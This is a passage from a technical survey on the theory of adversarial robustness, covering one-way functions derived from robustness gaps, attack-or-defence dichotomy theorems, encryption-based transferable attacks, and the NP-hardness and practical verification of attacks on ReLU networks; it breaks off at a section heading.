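In the signature constructions, the source of the data could produce both. For the classifier that must always answer, the source generates a signing key for each input x with label 0 and discards the key without signing x. If it signed x before discarding the key, it could write the valid signature over one copy to create an adversarial example. In the rejecting construction, the source could sign any x′ that fools the original classifier h. In the robust-hard task where the first bit reveals the label, it could find such an x′ by flipping that bit.

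More generally, a one-way function follows whenever the source can produce adversarial examples along with its data more often than efficient attackers can find them. Suppose the source can do this for 45% of inputs and efficient attackers for at most 5%. Consider the function that maps the source's random bits to h, x and y, with a mark if the source also has a winning x′. An attacker who could efficiently invert this function on 99% of its outputs would win the game at least 44% of the time, which contradicts the 5% limit.

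Garg and colleagues asked whether computational robustness gives one-way functions in general. The question is still open, and it is at least as hard as the famous older question of whether a hard sampler gives one-way functions, because a hard sampler is enough to build a classifier that only unbounded attackers can fool. Each input contains many copies of the label, a formula from the hard sampler encoded with an error-correcting code, and some padding. The classifier takes a majority vote over the copies of the label, unless the padding satisfies the formula, in which case it gives the wrong answer. If the copies and the code are long enough, an attacker with a budget equal to the length of the padding can't change the vote or the formula. An unbounded attacker can almost always fool the classifier by writing a solution to the formula into the padding, while an efficient attacker almost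 never finds one.

Separations of this kind therefore exist exactly when hard samplers do. A proof that they always imply one-way functions would also show that average-case hardness of NP implies one-way functions. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam call the question of whether it does "arguably the most important open problem in the foundations of Cryptography". Pessiland is complexity theorists' name for a hypothetical world in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) studies whether quantum cryptography could also fail in such a world, and still treats that world as possible.

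Pass and Venkitasubramaniam partly answer this by proving, apart from a technicality about input lengths, that average-case hardness of NP implies either one-way functions or a hard search problem in which every instance has a solution. Finding a collision in a hash function is an example of the second, since collisions always exist even if nobody has found one. A gap between computationally bounded and unbounded attackers therefore implies at least one of the two.

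A stronger assumption might imply more hardness. In the example with the formula, the defender can delete the rule about the padding and become robust against all attackers, even unbounded ones. Garg and colleagues' question could be easier to answer for tasks on which every efficiently learned classifier fails against unbounded attackers. In error correction, where the defender also designs the encoder, Silbak and Wichs derived one-way functions from robustness.

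### One-way functions from tasks that are hard to learn robustly

Degwekar and colleagues start from a different kind of hardness, one that hurts the defender. Their theorem concerns two distributions of inputs, D₀ for label 0 and D₁ for label 1, and has two conditions:

- A robust classifier R exists. For at least 90% of the inputs with each label, it gives the correct answer on every input within the budget.
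- Robust classification is hard to learn. There is an efficient perturbing algorithm P such that every efficiently learned classifier is correct on at most 60% of the inputs that P has changed.

If both hold, and an efficient program can draw from D₀ and D₁, then one-way functions exist.

The proof compares two distributions of changed inputs, P(D₀) and P(D₁). R outputs 1 on at least 90% of P(D₁) and at most 10% of P(D₀), so the two distributions are very different. But an efficient algorithm can hardly tell them apart. If it is correct at most 60% of the time, the share of inputs on which it outputs 1 differs by at most 20 percentage points between them.

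Let f be the function that takes a label b and some random bits, uses the bits to draw an input from D_b, and applies P to it. Suppose an efficient algorithm could invert f by picking at random among all the pairs of label and random bits that produce a given output. Because the distributions overlap so little, the label it recovers would be correct at least 82% of the time, which would give an efficient classifier that beats the 60% limit. So f must be hard to invert in this way, and a standard result shows how to turn any such function into an ordinary one-way function.

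The source here has the answer to its problem because the answer is the label, which it chooses before drawing the input. The sampler of Garg and colleagues also chooses the label, but the answer to its problem is the adversarial example, which it doesn't have.

The condition that an efficient program can draw the data is essential. Degwekar and colleagues also consider a version of their earlier task with a completely random function g on n-bit strings in place of the pseudorandom function. An unbounded classifier can look up the values of g, but an efficient one can't compute them, so it does no better than guessing once an attacker has overwritten the first bit. They prove this without any assumption. The result doesn't imply that one-way functions exist, because generating the data requires a table of g with 2ⁿ entries.

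With an efficient R, the same components resemble public-key encryption. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs. Ana photographs a cat to send a 0 or a dog to send a 1, then applies P to the picture before sending it. Ben uses R to recover the bit, while an eavesdropper with an efficiently learned classifier is correct at most 60% of the time.

Degwekar and colleagues point out that two things are missing. First, Ana needs a supply of fresh examples, which some tasks don't allow. In their task based on a pseudorandom function, for example, nobody can produce new examples without the secret key. Second, Ben needs a way to generate the task and R together, so that R can serve as his private key. No one has such a key for a natural task like recognizing cats. If people are the robust classifier, the eavesdropper can classify the picture by looking at it.

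### What "win-win" means

Degwekar and colleagues call their theorem a win-win result because either robust learning is possible and defenders get robust classifiers, or it isn't and cryptographers get a new one-way function, and perhaps a new form of public-key encryption. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so the gain in the second case is a new candidate whose security comes from the data instead of from factoring or lattices. Gluch and colleagues similarly describe their theorem, which guarantees either an attack or a defence, as a win-win.

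Degwekar and colleagues caution that their definition of "hard to learn" is a strong one. The perturbing adversary must be constructive, meaning that an efficient algorithm P finds the changes, and universal, meaning that the same P defeats every efficiently learned classifier. Ordinary attacks on neural networks are constructive but not universal, because they adapt each change to the network under attack.

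Universality is a strong requirement because the defender can apply P to his own training images, keep the correct labels and train on the results. P satisfies the definition only if no efficient learner gets past 60% even after training this way.

The caveat also weakens the favourable outcome. If a task yields no one-way function, the theorem implies that for every efficient P, some efficient learner is correct on more than 60% of the inputs P has changed. But the learner may depend on P, so the theorem doesn't imply that an efficient learner can find one classifier that withstands every efficient P, which is what a defender wants.

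A more realistic definition would let the adversary query the classifier before choosing his changes. Degwekar and colleagues don't know how to get one-way functions from this version. They can construct a universal adversary that defeats all classifiers running in time T, but he needs polynomially more time than T. For instance, he might need n⁴ steps to defeat every classifier that takes n² steps, and a classifier that takes n⁵ steps might still beat him. A one-way function has to be easy to compute but hard for every polynomial-time algorithm to invert, including algorithms that take much longer than computing the function does.

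*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* has a similar limitation. It shows that a transferable attack, one procedure that fools every defender below a given size, also produces two distributions that are far apart but hard to distinguish. This hardness holds only for algorithms up to a fixed size, so the usual construction of a pseudorandom generator from such a pair doesn't automatically apply.

### What follows for images

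Neither theorem applies directly to a set of photographs. Both describe what happens as inputs grow, but CIFAR-10 images have a fixed size. Both also require a program that generates the data. Garg and colleagues suggest choosing a label and using a generative model to produce the image, but any conclusion would then apply to the generated images rather than the photographs.

Suppose that these conditions hold and that efficient attackers on some image classifier do noticeably worse than unbounded ones. The theorem of Garg and colleagues then implies that formulas encoding attacks on images are hard on average. Most complexity theorists already believe that NP contains problems that are hard on average, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt that image classifiers can have such a gap. It is also not evidence for a gap, since the hard problems in NP may have nothing to do with images.

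If NP were easy on average, efficient attackers who see the model would find nearly every adversarial example that exists, so a defender could rely only on there being few of them.

Failed attacks don't establish the gap. For the adversarially trained network of Melis and colleagues, the attack and the certificates together show only that the risk against an unbounded attacker is between about 28% and about 100%. The verifier's timeouts show that the corresponding formulas are hard for that program. But those formulas may be hard because they have no solution, and a hard sampler must produce formulas that have one.

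The theorem of Degwekar and colleagues bears on the long record of broken defences. People recognize slightly altered photographs without trouble, so a robust classifier seems to exist. If robust image classification were also hard to learn in the theorem's strong sense, photographs of cats and dogs would yield a one-way function, which Degwekar and colleagues would find very surprising. They therefore suggest, as an optimistic interpretation, that robust classifiers for natural tasks can be learned efficiently but researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm.

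The broken defences are only weak evidence of hardness in this sense, because each attack was usually aimed at a particular network. The optimistic conclusion is similarly limited, because even if photographs contain no hidden cryptography, it guarantees a defender only a separate defence against each fixed attack. Neither theorem establishes how likely photographs are to contain such structure, which is an empirical question.

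A defender who wants to rely on the difficulty of attacking needs adversarial examples to exist but be impossible for any efficient attacker to find. Only the theorem of Garg and colleagues describes what this would require. The hardness that Degwekar and colleagues derive from images would instead be an obstacle to training, and it comes with an efficient attack that works on every learned classifier.

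## Theorems that guarantee either an attack or a defence

The theorems so far compare attackers limited to polynomial time with attackers who have no limit. In practice, both sides have finite computing power, and a defender wants to know how much more he needs than the attacker. Polynomial time is too coarse a measure to answer this, so more recent work gives each side an explicit circuit size and studies what happens when one side's is roughly the square of the other's.

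This work also drops the perturbation budget, so the attacker may send any input, including one he made up, as long as the defender can't tell it from natural data. This covers a spammer who writes his own message, which the rejecting signature construction did not stop. Some requirement like this is necessary, because otherwise the attacker could send bizarre inputs that no small circuit labels correctly.

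The data distribution and labelling rule are drawn at random before the two sides start. Both sides know the general kind of task, but they learn about the particular distribution and rule only from labelled examples. If the rule were always the same, a circuit could have the answers built in.

### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, by Gluch, Turan, Nagarajan and Pokutta, contains a proof that every learnable classification task has at least one of these:

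- An adversarial defence. The defender trains an accurate classifier, shows it to the attacker and receives a batch of inputs. He raises an alarm if the batch contains far too many inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but usually not if the batch is natural.
- A transferable attack. One procedure produces inputs that every defender below a given size gets wrong and can't tell from natural ones. The attacker never sees the defender's model.
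- A watermark, which lets the owner of a model show that someone has copied it. The owner trains the model and prepares trigger inputs. Anyone who takes the model and has little time to clean it will get the triggers wrong without noticing them. Someone who trains a new model at the owner's expense level can get them right, so wrong answers are evidence of copying.

The watermark's owner and the defender each have circuits of size about S, and their opponents stay somewhat below √S. The paper turns this into a rule of thumb. Against an attacker with budget T, a defender with budget T² can get a defence whenever one exists, and if a procedure with budget T² fails, that is evidence of a transferable attack. The second half is doubtful because the theorem shows that a suitable circuit exists but not how to find it, so a failed attempt may only mean that the defender tried the wrong circuit.

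The guarantees are also very weak. The guaranteed defence does not flag a natural batch with probability at least 13/24, and it misses a harmful batch with probability at most 11/24. Tossing a coin for each batch would make both probabilities 12/24.

Some simple tasks have much better defences, which hold even against unbounded attackers. In an example from a later paper by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, the inputs are numbers, and the label is 1 if the number is at least some unknown threshold and 0 otherwise. After seeing 1,000 random labelled examples, the defender knows that the threshold lies between the largest number labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. He flags every input in that gap, because his classifier can be wrong only there. On average, the gap contains only about 0.2% of natural inputs. Similar defences exist whenever the labelling rule comes from a class of bounded VC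 dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a class can produce.

### From three alternatives to two

In the later paper, Gluch and colleagues build on this theorem and show that the watermark is unnecessary. Trigger inputs that fool every fast defender who has the owner's model also fool fast defenders without it, so a watermark already contains a transferable attack.

They also redefine the two remaining alternatives. The defender now labels every input and may flag some of them. A wrong label still counts as an error if the input is flagged, and flags matter only in how often the defender uses them.

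Against a transferable attack with error c and flag gap s, every defender of the given size mislabels at least a fraction c of the attacker's inputs and flags them at a rate within s of the rate for natural inputs.

In an adversarial defence, the defender publishes a model that is accurate on natural inputs and a rule for flagging inputs, but keeps the random choices behind the rule private. Against every attacker of the given size, either the model's error on the attacker's inputs stays below a stated bound, or the rule flags those inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

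The theorem concerns classification tasks that circuits of size √S/(4 log S) can learn. Each such task has one of the following:

- a transferable attack of size O(S) against all defenders of size o(√S), or
- an adversarial defence of size O(S) against all attackers of size o(√S).

Here O(S) means at most a constant times S, and o(√S) means growing more slowly than √S. The proof uses no unproved assumptions. Which of the two works can change with the input length, so the theorem guarantees only that one of them works for at least half of all lengths.

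The result isn't obvious, because ruling out a transferable attack doesn't immediately give a defence. If no such attack exists, every attacker fails against some defender, but different attackers may fail against different defenders, whereas a defence requires one defender that withstands every attacker.

### Why one side must win

Consider a small game with two attacks and two defenders.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 |
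|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | resists | fails |
| Attack 2 | fails | resists |

Each of the two attacks beats a different one of the two defenders, so neither side has a choice that always wins. But if either side chooses by coin toss, the attack succeeds half the time, whatever the other side chooses.

The order of moves would normally matter. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) models an attack on a known classifier as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds, and a transferable attack as one in which both move at once. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the order makes no difference in a finite zero-sum game if the players may randomize. A player loses nothing by announcing his best mixture of strategies in advance, provided he keeps the outcome of the random choice secret, so the game has a single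 value regardless of who moves first.

Gluch and colleagues apply this to a game between all attackers and all defenders of size √S, up to logarithmic factors. The defender's payoff is a weighted sum of how often it labels the attacker's input correctly and how well its flags separate that input from natural inputs.

The square root comes from the size of the mixtures. There are roughly 2^(s log s) circuits of size s, far too many to combine. But Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that a nearly optimal mixture needs only about as many strategies as the logarithm of the number of opposing strategies, and that logarithm is about s log s here. Combining that many circuits of size s gives a circuit of size s², up to logarithmic factors, so the winner needs about the square of the opponents' circuit size.

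If the value of the game is low, the attacker's mixture keeps both parts of the payoff low against every small defender, so it is a transferable attack.

If the value is high, the defender has a mixture that does well against every small attacker. The mixture may be inaccurate on natural inputs, so he publishes an ordinary trained model f and uses the mixture only to flag inputs. During training he tosses a private coin to choose between two rules. One flags whatever the mixture flags, and the other flags every input that the mixture and f label differently.

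Suppose an attacker often fools f. If the mixture flags the attacker's inputs, the first rule detects the attack. Otherwise, because the value of the game is high, the mixture labels most of these inputs correctly, so it disagrees with f wherever f is wrong. Either these disagreements are more common than on natural inputs, and the second rule detects the attack, or f is not wrong very often, contrary to the assumption.

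Seeing f doesn't help the attacker much, because he could have trained such a model himself, and the game already includes attackers who do so. But he must not see the coin or the random choices in the mixture. The defence therefore allows white-box access to the model but depends on a secret in the flagging rule.

The second rule works only if each input has one correct label, so that when two labels for a photograph disagree, at least one must be wrong. It doesn't work for tasks like writing poems, where two different responses to the same request may both be fine.

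### How much the theorem guarantees

Gluch and colleagues compare their constants with those of the earlier theorem for a learner with 1% error on natural inputs. The earlier theorem's figures come from converting its three alternatives into two. Changes in the flag rate are in percentage points.

| Theorem | Attack: error at least | Attack: flag rate changes by less than | Defence: error below | Or flag rate changes by at least |
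|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 21% | 58 | 92% | 0.05 |
| New | 21% | 2 | 54% | 0.1 |
| Earlier | 10% | 80 | 44% | 0.0005 |
| New | 10% | 1 | 25% | 0.005 |

The attacks in the new theorem would worry a defender, since they guarantee a 21% error rate with almost no change in flagging. The defences are much weaker. Their error bound of 54% is worse than the 50% that random guessing gives with two labels on any input the attacker sends, although a guesser would also fail on natural inputs. The formula behind the table puts the defence's error bound above 2c + 2%, where c is the error that the attack would guarantee. With c at 21%, other settings can therefore lower the bound only to about 44%.

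The defence counts as a success if the flag rate moves by 0.1 percentage points, even if the attacker fools the model on every input. If the rule flags about half of natural inputs, which the definition permits, the defender needs about a million inputs to notice that shift and still wouldn't know which of them were adversarial. Noticing a shift of 0.005 percentage points would take about 400 million.

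The quadratic bound also has a large constant. The proof mixes ln(N)/(2γ²) circuits, where N is the number of opposing strategies and γ is the required accuracy. For the second row of the table, γ is about 0.00007, so ln(N) is multiplied by about 90 million. Against opponents of 1,000 gates, the winning side would need roughly 10¹⁵ gates, whereas squaring 1,000 gives only a million. A better proof might reduce this number.

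Gluch and colleagues consider both outcomes good news because a defender either gets a defence or learns that trying harder at the same budget is pointless. But the theorem gives no practical way to tell which case applies to a given task, so a defender working on image recognition gets neither benefit.

The result also differs from cryptography, where a short key makes the attacker's work vastly exceed the user's. Here the defender's computation has to be the square of the attacker's. This could be acceptable for a large company facing individuals, but it gives no protection against an opponent with as much computing power.

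### A transferable attack from public-key encryption

For some tasks, a transferable attack is easy to describe and needs no quadratic advantage. In a construction by Gluch and colleagues, each natural input contains a public key, an unencrypted bit y and an encryption of the same bit. The true label of any input with that key is the encrypted bit. A learner can label every natural input correctly by copying the unencrypted bit.

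The attacker takes the public key from an example, encrypts a random bit y, and writes a second, independent random bit y′ unencrypted. The two bits differ on about half of the attacker's inputs. Without the private key, no efficient defender can guess the encrypted bit noticeably better than chance, so any such defender errs on about half of these inputs. The defender also can't recognize the inputs whose bits differ, because that would reveal something about the encrypted bit.

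Making the two bits disagree every time wouldn't work, because a defender who always answered with the opposite of the visible bit would then be right on all the attacker's inputs. A transferable attack must beat this defender too.

The attacker has to encrypt only one bit, while the defenders may use any polynomial amount of computation. A transferable attack can also be built from one-way functions, without public-key encryption. In the task of Degwekar and colleagues, the first bit of the input reveals the label, and the rest hides it with a pseudorandom function, which can be built from one-way functions. An attacker can replace the first bit of a natural example with a random one. To find the true label or detect the change, a defender would have to predict the pseudorandom function at a new point.

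Gluch and colleagues can add an attack of this type to any classification task. They attach an encryption of 0 to each natural input and define the task so that an encryption of 1 flips the true label. Natural labels stay the same, but an attacker who encrypts a random bit makes the label unpredictable. As with the toy classifier at the start, the attack depends on an artificial rule, but here the rule is part of the task instead of the classifier. People decide the true label of a photograph, and an invisible ciphertext wouldn't change their decision. The construction shows that transferable attacks can exist, but it isn't evidence that ordinary image tasks have them.

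### Tasks with many correct answers

Encryption can also hide how difficult an input is. An earlier attack in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* does this with points on a circle, labelled by which side of a straight line through the centre they fall on. The attacker learns roughly where the line runs, picks a point close to it, encrypts the point and sends it. The defender can classify the point using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, but he can't see that the point is unusually hard to classify. An attacker with a budget of about 1/ε, enough to learn the line to within error ε, beats defenders with budgets up to about 1/ε².

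Gluch and colleagues use the same idea to construct a generative task, one where an input can have many valid answers, that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence. The task starts with a long computation that many processors can't finish much faster than one, such as repeatedly squaring a number modulo a large composite. Each question shows the state of the computation after ℓ steps, where ℓ is the question's level. A valid answer is any state at least √ℓ steps further on. Each state comes with a short proof of correctness that anyone can check and extend. Natural questions are easy, since half are at level 1, a quarter at level 2 and so on. The source of the questions encrypts half of them, which hides their levels.

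Suppose the defender has enough compute for a million steps of training. He runs the computation, stores some of the states along the way and publishes a model that returns a stored state. This model answers nearly all natural questions.

An attacker can defeat any such model by feeding it its own answers, since each valid answer is also a question at a higher level. Starting from level 1, about 2,000 rounds would take the attacker past a million steps. The model can't go much further than its training did, so it must eventually fail. The attacker encrypts the question the model couldn't answer and sends it half the time, and sends a natural unencrypted question the other half. The flagging rule can't detect the level, so this mixture looks natural. The model fails on at least about a quarter of these inputs.

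The defender might have hidden in the model a better program that works only on encrypted questions, so the attacker has to test the model on encrypted questions and check the answers. The task therefore uses identity-based encryption, which encrypts each message for a named identity, and natural examples supply keys for random identities. The attacker encrypts his questions for identities whose keys he has and the defender doesn't.

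A defender does much better by computing after seeing the question. He takes the state in the question and continues from it for √ℓ steps, homomorphically if the question is encrypted. Nobody with comparable compute can produce a valid question far beyond level one million, so about 1,000 steps are enough. Gluch and colleagues call this an active adversarial defence. It also rules out a transferable attack, because a single small defender withstands every attacker whose compute is proportional to that needed for full training.

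In this task, the active defence beats only fixed models that use little computation per question. The theorem limits a published model to well under 1,000 steps per question in this example. A model allowed more steps could include the whole active defence, so the comparison depends on how much computation each question gets.

A second task avoids this limitation by replacing steps of computation with digital signatures, which only the source of the data can make. The level of a question is now the number of different signatures its author can prove they know. A defender who trains on 10,000 examples and draws 400 fresh ones after seeing the question withstands attackers with up to 2,500 examples. A published model can't produce new signatures however long it runs, so the attacker can again feed the model's answers back to it until it fails.

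The guarantee covers only one exchange, however. With these numbers, the defender's answer has level 2,550, but his procedure handles questions only up to level 2,500. An attacker who could send the answer back as a new question would win the second round, unless the defender collected more signatures.

Both separations depend on having many valid answers. In classification, the defender could put the active defence inside his flagging rule and flag any input where its label differs from the published model's. This would turn the active defence into an ordinary one of about the same total size.

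Gluch and colleagues present their result as formal evidence for the experimental finding that reasoning models often resist attacks better when they compute for longer. This support is limited, because their active defences answer without using the published model. These defences carry out a separate calculation with a proof attached, which isn't much like a language model reasoning for longer about a suspicious request.

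### Assumptions and open questions

The generative results need strong assumptions, while the dichotomy needs none. Both tasks use identity-based fully homomorphic encryption. The first also requires a computation that resists parallel speed-up and a proof system that can extend a proof one step at a time. The second also requires hard-to-forge signatures and short zero-knowledge proofs that show someone knows the signatures without revealing them.

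The encryption must also take a fixed amount of time per operation, however long the computation gets. In some standard schemes, each operation becomes slower as the computation gets longer. The known remedy requires the further assumption that it is safe to publish an encryption of a scheme's own secret key. Gluch and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the limitation, not to find the weakest assumptions for it.

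The gap in the generative task is slightly less than quadratic because parallel processors may speed up the computation a little. If they could reduce τ steps to τ^0.9, for example, the active defender would need about S^0.56 steps instead of √S.

This leaves two questions open. One is whether every learnable generative task has an attack or a defence when the stronger side has a quadratic advantage, or at least some polynomial one. The existing proof doesn't extend to generative tasks, because a defender who sees two different answers can't conclude that either is wrong. The other is whether some classification task has neither an attack nor a defence when the advantage is less than quadratic. The generative example doesn't settle this, because its active defence would become an ordinary defence if each question had only one right answer.

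## NP-hardness of attacking ReLU networks and defences built on it

The separations described so far come from tasks designed to have them. The argument that attackers face a hard problem is more direct for ordinary neural networks, because finding an adversarial example is NP-complete. But NP-completeness only means that the problem is hard in the worst case, and an attacker may never encounter the hard cases.

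### Writing a formula into a network

A ReLU network combines additions, multiplications by constants and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without the ReLUs it would be linear, and an attacker could find adversarial examples efficiently by linear programming (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, 2026). Each ReLU is either off and outputs 0, or on and passes its input through unchanged. The network becomes linear again once we fix which ReLUs are on, but 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

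Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to write a satisfiability problem into such a network. They used 3SAT, in which the formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 0 or 1, the clause "q₁ or q₂ or q₃" has the value

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

A negated variable is written as 1 minus the variable, so the clause "a or not b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(b − a − c). This is 0 for a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and 1 for the other seven assignments. The network adds up the values of the clauses, and a formula with m clauses is true exactly when the sum is m.

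The reduction works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. If every input is ½, every clause has the value 1, even in a formula that has no solution. The hard part is therefore forcing each input to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues printed a condition for this purpose, but every value between 0 and 1 meets it. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives a simple condition that works, x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds only for x = 0 and x = 1.

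Katz and colleagues allowed any linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that the special case of finding adversarial examples is no easier. In their construction, every coordinate of the original input is ½ and the attacker may change each by up to ½, so he can reach any point with coordinates between 0 and 1. The network rounds each coordinate above ½ to 1 (true) and any other to 0 (false). This takes two ReLUs per coordinate and is possible because computers store inputs with finite precision. The network outputs 0 on the original input. On any other input, it outputs 1 if the rounded values satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise.

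An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution, and anyone who finds such an example can read the solution from it. The problem is also in NP, since running the network is enough to check an adversarial example. The complementary problem, proving that no adversarial example exists, is coNP-complete. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows the same for several other definitions of robustness.

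Restricting the network's shape doesn't make verification much easier. Sälzer and Lange found that verification is already NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it remains hard even for networks with a single input. That input encodes a whole truth assignment in its base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64.

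### Choosing robust parameters

Marro and Lombardi then proved that choosing parameters that make a ReLU network robust at even one input is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP on its first level. The defender needs parameters for which every changed input fails, while the attacker needs only one changed input that works. Questions of the form "is there a choice that withstands every reply?" make up the second level. Complexity theorists generally believe that some of these questions would stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in a single step.

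In the proof, some of the formula's variables are parameters, which the defender chooses, and the others are inputs, which the attacker chooses. Take the formula (p or y) and (p or not y), where p is a parameter and y is an input. If p = 1, the formula is always true, so every input except the original one is an adversarial example. If p = 0, the formula reduces to y and not y, which is always false, so no attack can succeed. With hundreds of variables, the defender has a huge number of choices, and even checking whether a single choice prevents all attacks is coNP-complete.

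In the worst case, defending is harder than attacking. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this helps explain why attackers have broken so many defences. The theorem gives only weak support for that, because it depends on a rule about which parameters the defender may use. In the hard cases, every parameter must be 0 or 1, and the rest of the network is fixed. (As printed, the theorem requires only that the parameters be robust if they are permitted, which any forbidden choice satisfies trivially. The proof correctly requires them to be both permitted and robust.) The designer of an ordinary network could set all the weights in the last layer to zero, and the network would give every input the same label. It would be perfectly robust but useless. The theorem doesn't require accuracy, so it doesn't address the difficulty defenders have in practice with being robust and accurate at once.

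### Counter-Attack

The theorem also covers only defenders who fix their parameters in advance. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence, Counter-Attack, that acts when an input arrives. Given an ordinary classifier f and a radius ε, it runs an exact attack on each input, which always finds an adversarial example if there is one. If the attack finds an input within ε that f labels differently, Counter-Attack flags the original input instead of answering. Otherwise it outputs f's label.

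Suppose an attacker changes x to x′, which is within ε of x and has a different label. Then x is also within ε of x′, so the exact attack on x′ succeeds and Counter-Attack flags x′. This argument also holds against unbounded attackers, because it doesn't rely on hardness.

The guarantee is less valuable than it sounds, because Counter-Attack also flags the clean input x. Suppose f mislabels 5% of clean inputs, and another 35% have an adversarial example within ε. Against f alone, an unbounded attacker wins on 40% of inputs. With Counter-Attack, the attacker can no longer get a wrong label on the 35%, but the user gets no answer on them, even when nobody attacks. In the security game of Garg and colleagues, rejecting a clean input counts as an error, so the risk is still 40%. Replacing wrong answers with rejections is useful if a person can take over, but it doesn't change the share of inputs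 that f handles robustly.

If f's adversarial examples were infeasible to find, Counter-Attack would increase the risk against efficient attackers, because it would find those examples itself and reject inputs that f alone would have labelled correctly.

Attacking becomes hard only when the attacker's budget ε′ exceeds ε. The attacker then has to find an x′ that f mislabels and that has no differently labelled input within ε. This problem again has the form "is there a choice that withstands every reply?", and Marro and Lombardi proved that it is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Running the defence only requires solving first-level problems, so attacking is harder than defending in the worst case. A classifier that runs in polynomial time can't achieve this, because attacking it is always in NP.

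The worst case may again be far from the typical one. If the boundary between two labels is roughly straight near x and lies at distance d, the attacker can cross it and continue in the same direction. Once the new input is slightly more than d + ε from x, no input within ε of it has the original label, so Counter-Attack accepts the wrong label. Marro and Lombardi expect fooling Counter-Attack to be easy in practice when ε′ is much larger than ε.

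The defence also takes a lot of computation. In the experiments, an exact solver computed the distance to the nearest adversarial example for about 4,500 images, each on nine networks. This took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one per image and network, including test runs and a set of faster attacks. The solver could spend up to two hours on its main run for an image, but failed to find the exact distance in 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases. The networks were tiny, with between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters, and the best of them classified only 55.81% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Counter-Attack only has to check whether an adversarial example exists within one radius, which is easier than finding the exact distance, but even a minute would be too long for a system that reads traffic signs.

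### Why worst-case hardness protects nobody

If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can attack every network at every input. But a defender uses one network, with inputs from one distribution. NP-completeness does not rule out an efficient algorithm that finds 99.9% of the adversarial examples in that setting, which would be disastrous for the defender.

Cryptographers have made the mistake of relying on a problem's NP-hardness when the instances their system generated were easy. In 1978 Merkle and Hellman published a public-key encryption system based on the knapsack problem, which is to find numbers from a list that add up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete, but the recipient has to be able to decrypt, so each public key was an easy list transformed to look like a hard one. In 1982 Shamir showed how to recover an easy list from the public key in polynomial time.

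This is why cryptography relies on average-case hardness. A real gap between efficient and unbounded attackers would imply a hard sampler, as an earlier section explained, but the NP-completeness of attacks doesn't provide such a sampler.

Worst-case hardness hurts the defender more than the attacker. To guarantee robustness, the defender has to rule out attacks on every input, including the hard ones, while an attacker who gets stuck on one image can usually try another.

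Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that the hardness of exact verification does not depend on finely tuned weights. The proof starts from Boolean formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. It encodes each formula as a network with four ReLUs per clause, then adds random noise of about 0.0005 to every weight. With m clauses, the network's largest output differs between the two cases by an amount proportional to m, and the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that was efficient on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

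This is stronger than ordinary NP-hardness but weaker than what cryptography needs. The noise is random, but it is added to a worst-case network. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### What exact verifiers can now handle

An exact attack is a complete verifier, a program that either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. Such programs use branch and bound. The verifier first computes a rough bound on the network's output. If the bound doesn't settle the question, it picks a ReLU, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and bounds each of them. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that this takes exponential time in the worst case, and that faster methods don't guarantee an answer.

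In practice, verifiers have improved a great deal. In 2017, Katz and colleagues took 14,560 seconds, about four hours, to answer one robustness query about a network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs from a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 queries about networks from the same system, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The table shows the best tool's results on some of the other tests.

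| Networks | Queries | Average time limit | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables | 100 | 100 s | 100% |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 1,200 s | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier, 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 100 s | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| Networks trained to be certifiable, mostly on hard queries | 60 | 360 s | 63% |

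The first row uses the same kind of network as the NP-completeness proof, and four different tools solved all 100 instances. The formulas are small, and every tool would eventually fail on longer ones. But containing a 3SAT formula isn't enough to make a network hard to attack.

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than it looks from the parameter count, because some queries let only one pixel change. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. The last row comes from a larger run of 60,000 queries on six networks. A leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per query, timed out on 5% of them overall and on 14% for one of the networks. The 63% figure is low because the organizers deliberately included many slow queries and timeouts in their sample.

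### How close ordinary attacks come

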